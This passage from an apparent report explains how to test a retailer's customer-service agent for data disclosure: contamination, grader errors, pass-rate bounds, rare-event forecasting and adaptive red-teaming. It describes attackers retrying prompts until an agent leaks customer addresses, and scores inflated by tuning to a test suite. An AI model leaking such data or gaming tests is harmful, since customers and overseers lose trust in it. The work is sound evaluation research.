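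The University of York wrote its guidance on defined operating scenarios with robots and autonomous vehicles in mind. An engineer can define many scenarios for a delivery robot by surface, slope, light and weather, and can measure how much of each range the tests covered, but free text has no such parameters. The guidance also warns that developers struggle to specify and verify their assumptions about the environment, and that learned models can be hard to analyse because nobody can fully explain them.

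More specific standards are being developed. ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), at the final-draft stage, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Two other parts are closer to the retailer's needs. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* will give guidance on planning and carrying out adversarial tests, and its *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* will cover systems such as chatbots. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, still listed the red-teaming part as under development in January. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations for their own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

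### Keeping test cases out of training

A test suite loses value once the people who build the system have seen it. If the cases enter the training data, which testers call contamination, the model can adapt to those particular wordings, and its score will overstate how well it does on others. Engineers can cause the same problem without training by adjusting a system prompt or a filter until the system passes the suite.

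This can happen without anyone cheating. In February the agent failed 12 of its 5,000 cases. Suppose the engineers add those 12 conversations to the filter's training data, and the agent then passes all 5,000 cases when the testers rerun the suite. The retest shows that the agent now handles those 12 conversations, but it might still fail ten of 5,000 new cases written by the same testers. For the refund rule, passing a previously failed case is good evidence of a wider fix, because repairing a branch repairs every input that follows it. With a learned filter, nobody knows how far the repair extends beyond the 12 examples.

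The long-standing basic remedy is to test the model on data that played no part in building it, as both the ISO/IEC overview and the York guidance call for. But training and test data can be too similar even if they have no sentences in common. If the engineers train the filter on a thousand conversations that use the testers' template with only the names changed, the test remains easy even though every test string is new to the filter. The retailer should therefore separate training and test cases by template or author as well as by exact wording.

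More detailed advice comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments until the end of March. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Both documents mainly concern capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and the July guidance explicitly excludes tests of safeguards. Much of the advice on handling data and graders still applies to such tests, but a company that cites either document in support of a safeguard test is using it outside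 its main purpose.

The July guidance divides the cases into three separate sets. Evaluators study two to five cases to understand how the model behaves, use 70–80% to adjust prompts and settings, and save the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. The guidance lists reporting results on the data used for adjustment among the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they seem wrong for the retailer. They would leave it 1,000 to 1,500 cases for its final test, where it needs most of its cases because disclosures are rare.

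A reserved set also becomes less useful each time the retailer sees the failures and changes the agent in response, because it has then used those cases for tuning. Quarterly testing therefore needs new cases each quarter, which costs more than rerunning the old ones. If the retailer also wants to compare quarters, it can keep some old cases and report the scores on old and new cases separately. If the score rises on the old cases but doesn't change on the new ones, that would suggest the engineers are fitting the agent to the old cases.

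Secrecy helps, and the July guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST is launching a programme that gives researchers a sequestered environment for testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will use blind test data and start with large models that handle both images and text. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a hidden test suite. An independent auditor could partly solve this by reading the private cases and reporting on their variety. Private cases can also leak through the test itself. Whenever the testers send a prompt to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives a copy, and the retailer depends on a contract to keep it out of later training.

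### Deciding which answers are failures

The count of 12 disclosures also depends on the grader, which may be a person, a program or a model. Two careful people can grade the same answer differently where the policy has no rule, and rereading the transcript won't resolve their disagreement. For example, the policy has no rule on whether the agent may confirm that an email address has an account.

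The retailer could have two people separately grade the same few hundred answers, examine each disagreement, and add a rule or an example to the policy wherever it was unclear. It should do this before anyone sees the full results, or it could settle the doubtful cases in its own favour. Publishing how often the two graders agreed would let readers see how much of the score depends on judgement. Even 10 disagreements in 5,000 answers could matter, because that is nearly as many as the number of failures.

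People also make plain mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a review of test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. Reviewers raised 147 suspected problems in one batch, and a second check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. A benchmark's answer key can be wrong too. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a widely used test for customer-service agents. The errors made agents that had solved the task look overconfident.

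Companies use language models as graders to avoid paying people to read 5,000 conversations every quarter. The graders' error rates vary a good deal. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make models with audio input refuse harmful requests, compared a model grader with human reviewers on 500 answers. The grader caught 183 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe (98.4%), but it also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (13.7%). In all 43 cases, the tested model had refused and then added harmless material about the topic, such as advice on prevention. The grader agreed with people on 91% of the answers. But if the retailer's agent disclosed data in 1% of cases, a grader with these error rates would flag about 14.5% of all cases, and over nine-tenths of the flags would be false.

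The choice of grader can change how many answers count as unsafe, and the effect can be larger in some languages than in others. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, grade about 3,150 answers in ten languages. They found 9 and 8 unsafe answers in English, but 34 and 49 in Korean. Across all ten languages, one grader found 417 unsafe answers and the other found 478, about 15% more, though the paper calls the difference minor, at 1.93% of all answers. A company could improve its reported safety by choosing the more lenient grader, without changing its model.

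*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance. A disclosure by hint is probably closer to the second kind, since the answer doesn't look harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that graders get worse when the attack, the tested model or the data changes, and that a tester who generates many candidate attacks will collect the grader's false positives. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and the testers try each case 100 times and count it as failed if the grader flags any answer. If the errors are independent, about 63% of the cases in which the agent never disclosed anything will count as failures.

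Sometimes a model grader notices a problem but the conversation still passes. In another batch from the ordering agent, which serves a coffee brand in Singapore, the automated gate passed all 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Zhang and colleagues found that the gate never used the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded check. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes concerned the customer's cart or order confirmation. The grader's scoring sheet offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

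This is a small study of one product, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the fault is simple enough that other companies could easily have it, and an auditor can check for it with little effort. She can insert a conversation containing an obvious disclosure and follow it through the grader, the stored result and the dashboard to see whether any of them flags it.

The International Network recommends comparing a model grader with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders or scoring sheets. It also warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For the retailer, this might mean counting leaked card numbers, which a program can find, and neglecting hints about where someone lives. The Network also recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader. An auditor can use these logs to have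 a sample regraded under a clearer policy without rerunning the test.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the retailer knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the total even though it can't tell which individual grades are wrong. The correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests. The grader flags some of the real failures, according to its detection rate, and some of the safe answers, according to its false-positive rate:

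flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the form that appears in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a grader flags 3% of answers, detects 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. In a suite of 5,000 answers, the grader flags 150, of which about 101 are real failures and 49 are false alarms, and it misses about 25 other real failures.

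The raw rate was too high in this example, but it can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With the error rates above, false alarms outnumber missed failures when the true rate is below about 4.8%, so the raw rate overstates the problem. At higher true rates, missed failures are more numerous and the raw rate understates it. So a company can't safely call its raw rate a cautious upper limit just because its grader tends to be strict. The *SARSteer* grader would overstate risk over most of the range, but only because its false-positive rate is much higher than its miss rate.

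To use the formula, the retailer must estimate both error rates from answers that people have also graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when the two rates in the denominator are close, small errors in the estimates produce large changes in the corrected result. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the human-graded sample. In one of their examples, about 200 human-graded answers narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. That may be enough for comparing two chatbots on helpfulness, but it is far too wide for an agent that fails a fraction of 1% of the time.

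When failures are rare, the correction can produce a negative failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with GPT-5.4 as the grader, judging whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The model got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right, so its false-positive rate was about 3.2%. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of a set as similar, the formula gave a negative number, and the researchers set the estimate to zero. In a safety claim, that zero would mean only that false positives could account for every flag.

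The retailer's 12 flags in 5,000 are a rate of 0.24%. If the grader detects 80% of disclosures, the estimate depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated true rate | Estimated disclosures in 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 9 |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 2 or 3 |
| 1% | Negative, so zero | 0 |

To distinguish the second row from the third, the retailer would need to know whether the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe answers or two in 1,000. A human-graded sample of 200 answers is too small to determine this, and even a few thousand would leave considerable doubt. The problem is worse if the gate never flags anything, because the formula then can't recover the true rate, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

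People should read all 12 flagged answers to remove the false alarms, which takes about an hour. If 9 are real and the detection rate is 80%, there were about 11 disclosures in all, so the grader missed about 2. Finding those among the 4,988 unflagged answers is much harder, because a random sample of 500 would probably contain neither. The testers can instead plant known disclosures among the answers and count how many the grader catches. But people tend to write obvious examples, and the grader may catch those more often than the subtler disclosures in real transcripts.

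The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the suite as on the human-graded sample. If a new kind of attack lowers its detection rate from 80% to 50%, a flagged rate of 3% means a true rate of about 4.1%, but a correction using the old detection rate still gives 2.5%. The retailer should therefore have people grade a new sample whenever it changes the attacks, the agent or the grader. Lee and colleagues also treat human judgement, with any disagreement already resolved, as the truth, so the formula can only estimate what the human graders would have counted, and the corrected rate will leave out confirmed email addresses if those graders never regarded them as disclosures.

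## What a pass rate proves statistically

Suppose the retailer repairs the agent after February's 12 failures and pays for 5,000 new cases in May, and the agent passes all of them. Assume for now that the graders made no mistakes. The retailer can truthfully report a 100% pass rate, but the agent's real failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

### The bound after a clean run

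If the agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that failing one makes it no more likely to fail another, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, the agent would pass 5,000 tests in a row less than 1% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that the rate is lower. If p were 0.01%, it would pass them all 61% of the time, so a clean run does little to rule out that rate. At 2 million conversations a month, a 0.01% rate would mean 200 disclosures a month.

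The usual convention is to find the rate at which a clean run would happen exactly 5% of the time, and to treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so with more than a few dozen tests the bound is close to 3/n. For 5,000 clean tests it is 0.06%, or about 1,200 disclosures in 2 million monthly conversations. That is the highest number the test does not rule out, and the true number may be much lower. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. If February's 12 failures were all real, the bound is 0.39%.

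The 95% is how often the method works, and people tend to infer too much from it about any one agent. If a certifier tested 200 agents, each with a true failure rate of 0.06%, about ten would get a perfect score. A buyer who sees only the perfect scores can't tell these agents from better ones.

### What the tests are a sample of

Converting 0.06% into 1,200 disclosures is valid only if each test is a random draw from the agent's operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use. The retailer's suite doesn't meet this condition, because testers wrote every case to extract data, whereas most customers want to know where their parcel is. The 1,200 figure therefore only illustrates the scale of the problem.

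Suppose one real conversation in 500 is an attempt to extract data, and these attempts resemble the testers'. That would be 4,000 attempts a month, and a rate of 0.06% would allow two or three disclosures. The suite provides almost no evidence about the other 1,996,000 conversations, in which the agent might disclose something by accident, such as by telling a husband when his wife's parcel will arrive. If real attackers are better than the testers, the bound doesn't hold for the 4,000 either.

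*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about conventional programs. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

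The retailer could add a second suite, a random sample of real conversations from its logs, and report the two results separately. If the agent passed every test in the second suite, 3/n would be roughly the 95% upper bound on its failure rate with real customers, as long as future customers resemble past ones and nobody changes the agent. Replaying these conversations is awkward, though. A tester can replay a customer's first message exactly, but the later messages were replies to what the old agent said, and the new agent may say something else.

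### Fifty templates with a hundred variants each

Suppose the testers produced the 5,000 cases from 50 templates, each with 100 variants that change the names, the wording and the excuse. If the agent resists one variant of a template, it will probably resist the next, so the second test adds less information than the first did. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard correction is:

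effective number of tests = total tests / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between results within a template. When r is 0, variants of one template are no more alike in their results than cases from different templates, and when r is 1, they all pass or all fail. Assuming r is 0.2, the 5,000 tests give only as much information as 5,000 / 20.8, or about 240, independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.06% to about 1.2%.

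| Correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | about 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 0.05 | about 840 | 0.36% |
| 0.2 | about 240 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

A modest correlation can raise the bound this much because the weakness may be concentrated in a few templates. One way to get a correlation of 0.2 is for most templates to be harmless and a few to be weak spots, where about a fifth of the variants succeed. A hundred variants would almost certainly expose a weak spot, so a clean run means that none of the 50 templates was one. But 50 harmless templates can't rule out that 5.8% of all possible templates are weak spots, which would make the overall success rate about 1.2% (a fifth of 5.8%). The correction is only a rule of thumb, because the same correlation can arise in other ways. If weakness varies more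 smoothly from one template to another, following a beta distribution, the bound is roughly 0.4%, still about seven times the naive figure.

The 0.2 is an assumption, and testers can't check it against the May results, because they estimate this correlation from how failures cluster and the May run had no failures. Every row of the table is consistent with 5,000 passes. A strong correlation also makes a misleading clean run more likely. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass 5,000 independent cases less than 1% of the time, but 95% of the time if all the variants of a template pass or fail together.

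Evidence about the correlation has to come from other results. If the February suite had the same structure, the retailer can check whether its 12 failures came from 12 templates or mostly from one. The testers could also run the May suite with the agent's filter switched off, which should produce more failures to study. Either way, they would have to assume that the repaired agent's failures cluster the same way.

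Writing more templates is simpler. With 500 templates of 10 variants each and the same correlation of 0.2, the 5,000 cases provide about as much information as 1,800 independent tests, and the bound falls to 0.17%. An auditor could reasonably ask how many templates there are before looking at the number of cases.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) treats these problems more generally. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly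 in generalized accuracy. The retailer's promise to shoppers depends on the agent's generalized accuracy, but "the agent passed these 5,000 cases" is a claim about benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Such a model estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as random draws from a larger population. It can then split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The researchers tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. One group of the language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about small data tables and a set about logical fallacies. The group answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but its accuracy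 varied more from one table question to another.

The retailer could use that split to decide where to spend its money. If the variation is mostly between cases, it needs new cases, and if the agent is inconsistent on the same case, running each case several times also helps. The benchmarks contained plenty of wrong answers to analyse, but when an agent passes everything, there is no variation to split, and the retailer would have to bring in results from earlier versions or other agents. The mixed model also rests on more assumptions than a simple average does, though it offers some ways to check them. Keller and colleagues want evaluators to disclose whichever assumptions they make.

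### Why auditors can use 60 items

Auditors draw conclusions from much smaller samples. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who examines 60 items, finds no deviations from the control, and concludes that the true deviation rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. This agrees with the formula for a clean run, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% for 60 items. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the rate exceeding 5% is too high. With two deviations, the upper bound is about 10%.

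Small samples are enough for auditors because they accept a much higher failure rate. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when she has other evidence too. These rates are sensible for approvals. If the shop supervisor forgot to sign 5% of refunds, most of those refunds were probably proper anyway, and the auditor also tests the accounts directly. But a disclosure is itself the harm, and a 5% rate across 2 million conversations a month would mean 100,000 disclosures.

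The auditor also has an easier population to sample. Every refund in the quarter is on a list, so she can pick a random sample that represents what happened, whereas the retailer has no list of the attacks people will try. She needed only about ten attempts to test the automated refund rule.

A sample with no misstatements still leaves some doubt about the rest of the accounts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) calls the minimum allowance for sampling risk in this case "basic precision". Under the manual, auditors add this allowance to the errors they found before judging whether the accounts could be materially wrong. A safety report could likewise print "0 failures, upper bound 0.06%" instead of a "100%" pass rate.

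A bigger sample doesn't reduce what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, which includes choosing the wrong procedure and overlooking an error in a document the auditor examined. The grader's mistakes are of this kind. If the grader catches only 80% of disclosures, the bound after a clean run rises from 0.06% to 0.075%, and if it never catches hints, no number of tests will reveal them.

### Showing that failures are extremely rare

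The retailer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, which would still allow two disclosures a month. At 5,000 tests a quarter, running them would take 150 years.

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem, with targets such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to run to see one failure at that rate. It would take more than a million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and Butler and Finelli note that the problem is harder if it changes.

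They also examined a shortcut in which engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate to the rate after the last fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 over six fixes. The trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation target. But later bugs cause failures more and more rarely, and finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a milder form of the same pattern in data from a command and control system, where total testing time had to grow nearly twelvefold for the average time between failures to grow less than fourfold. The retailer takes the same shortcut if it argues that fixing every failure so far must have made the agent very safe.

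The retailer's target of one in a million is far more modest than the aircraft makers', and a chatbot doesn't have to run in real time. Butler and Finelli's figures show that a system may need only days of testing if it rarely receives inputs but engineers can test it quickly. The retailer could run 3 million conversations in parallel if it were willing to pay for them, but writing 3 million cases that aren't variants of each other would be much harder. Grading would also be a burden, since a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to read.

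Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards to get a combined rate is justified only if their misses are independent. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss one attack in 100, independence would mean that together they miss one in a million. Butler and Finelli criticise this calculation for redundant programs, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the rest are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, if one filter misses an attack, the next may well miss it too.

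Testing without seeing a failure doesn't reveal this correlation either. In Butler and Finelli's example, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely see no coincident failure. They might then conclude that the programs were independent and report a reliability hundreds of times too high. To find out how often all three of its safeguards miss the same attack, the retailer has to test them together, and the 3/n bound applies to those tests too.

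### What earlier evidence can add

People rarely judge a system on one test alone. They may know that the supplier's earlier models did well, or that its engineers follow good practice. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the test results. An observer states a prior belief about the failure rate, then uses the data to update it to a posterior belief.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing beforehand, using one particular mathematical form of ignorance. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, this observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

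t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. If the observer counted conversations instead of hours, they would give the agent an even chance of getting through its next 5,000 conversations without a disclosure, and about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through a month. This estimate again assumes that the tests are random draws from real use.

A more favourable prior improves the odds, but it has to be very strong. An observer can give the agent an even chance of a clean month after 5,000 tests only if their prior is equivalent to about 1,995,000 clean conversations, in which case the tests supply a quarter of one per cent of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a thousand-hour test can justify belief in a typical life of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed it before the test started.

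A good record supports such a belief less than people expect. If a company's method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the eleventh system falls short. This calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and measuring it between a language model and its retrained version seems at least as hard. A clean record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, though in their view not dramatically more.

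They prefer to avoid needing such reliability from complex software at all. They cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needed separate protection. Standards still recommend statistical testing within its limits. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends it for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

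### Forecasting failures too rare to see

All the bounds so far use only whether each test passed. But an agent that passes two tests may have come much closer to failing one than the other. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal in one test might get a disclosure once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

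They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test and look at the highest values, because most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability rises in a fairly regular way. The example below uses invented figures.

| Prompt | Chance that it produces a disclosure | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10^−6 | Measured |
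| Worst in 1,000 | 10^−4 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. If p is the elicitation probability, the score −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

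The main experiment used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. It compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

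Those are good results for a difficult problem, but some forecasts must have been far off. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts also have no margins of error, so a company can't use them the way it would use the 95% bound.

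The main experiment also used an easy measurement, mostly the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. A computer can calculate this in a single pass if it has access to the model's word probabilities. A disclosure is harder to measure because it can take many forms, and a company that rents its model may not get those probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

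Later work has reduced the computation needed to measure the individual probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful ones. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The 74% figure depends on a very accurate grader, since even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 answers.

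Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 answers each time. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which the retailer doesn't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal signals but needs no unsafe version. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts the sampling towards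 half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

An estimate this small is harder to check. One that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high wastes the auditor's time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score competing estimation methods, for probabilities as low as one in a billion, that lets the evaluator penalise the two errors differently. For a promise such as the retailer's, estimates that are too low should receive the heavier penalty.

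Better estimates for each prompt don't determine which prompts to measure. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no hostile intent, could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. They could still predict the average and worst risk on unseen requests from a test set, again with extreme value theory. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models, including two frontier systems, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their simulated deployment from the same distribution, and their simulated users didn't adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

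## Testing against people who search for failures

Someone who wants another customer's address can try again after every refusal, while a customer who wants to know where her parcel is asks once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks would therefore have about a 63% chance of failing at least once against a person who tries 1,000 times. Even a success rate of 0.06% per attempt, which the retailer's clean run in May could not rule out, would give that person a 45% chance of succeeding.

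Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the retailer. Extra variants of an idea that the filter detects add little to the attacker's chances, just as extra variants of one template add little to a test suite. But he learns from refusals which ideas to drop, so his 500th attempt may be much better than his first. Once an attempt works, a similar one will probably work too, and he can tell other people about it. The retailer can respond, for example by suspending accounts after repeated refusals, though the attacker may open a new one.

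An average failure rate leaves all of this out. Imagine two agents that have the same average failure rate of 0.1% on a large suite. Agent A has a 0.1% chance of failing on every case, so an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for each address. Agent B always refuses 999 cases in 1,000 and always fails on the remaining one. An attacker who tries cases at random also needs about 1,000 attempts to get the first address from agent B, but can then repeat the case that worked and get another address with every attempt, so agent B could lose the whole customer database.

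### Four ways to look for failures

In adaptive testing, the tester studies the safeguard's responses and changes approach accordingly. Human red-teamers usually work this way, and a program can too. A fixed suite sends the same cases however the safeguard responds. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for failures and pays for those that meet its rules.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A claim it can support |
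|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | The same prepared cases for every version | The share of cases that fail | Version 3.3 fails fewer of these cases than version 3.2 |
| Human red-teaming | A few skilled people, a goal and a number of hours | Working attacks, and a record of the effort behind them | These people did not reach this goal in this time with this access |
| Automated adaptive testing | A search program and a computing budget | Working attacks, and the cost of finding them | This program found nothing within this budget |
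| Bug bounty | Outsiders, a reward and rules for claiming it | Reports of varying quality | Nobody who took part earned the full reward |

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than an unsuccessful search. If a red-teamer gets a real customer's address, the retailer's claim is false, however she did it. If she gets nothing, the value of the result depends on how hard she tried. A bounty that nobody enters also produces no reports, so a company that cites one should publish how many people took part, for how long, and for what reward.

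The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has used most of these methods. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the trade-off between automated tests and expert red-teaming. Automated tests take a few days and can cover many areas, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Expert red-teaming is deeper and more natural, but it covers fewer areas and usually tries each scenario only once. The most thorough round of tests can take several weeks.

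To save time, the institute planned to start with automated tests and bring in people when the results looked concerning. It considered how far automated tests can replace human testing an open question. The plan seems poorly suited to safeguards, because a safeguard that is weak only against adaptive attackers would pass the automated tests and never reach the human testers. Adaptive testers have defeated defences that passed fixed tests. The institute also judged the science too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, a year before AIUC launched its certificate.

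### Starting from the attacker

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps. The institute wrote them for developers whose models could help people do serious harm, but they also suit the retailer.

The developer first states the requirement, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions about them. The retailer might write that a person with an ordinary customer account and no help from staff cannot get the agent to disclose another customer's data. This is still too loose, because it covers both a customer's former husband with a free weekend and a criminal group with 500 accounts. Evidence that the agent would resist the husband may be very weak evidence that it would resist the group.

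The developer then describes its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The description helps in planning the tests. For instance, if the retailer exempts its red-teamers from account suspensions so that they can keep working, their results will cover the filter but not the suspensions.

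The third step is to gather evidence, such as red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, fixed tests, and automated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute wants third parties either to collect this evidence or to assess what the developer collected. The developer also plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute suggests showing this justification to outsiders for criticism. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case built on such evaluations.

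AIUC-1's requirement B001 starts from a taxonomy of risks, whereas the institute starts from a requirement and, ideally, an attacker. The institute's approach better helps settle how much testing is enough. Twenty hours by a skilled tester is a serious trial if the retailer is worried about a man with a free weekend, but a brief one if it is worried about the criminal group.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

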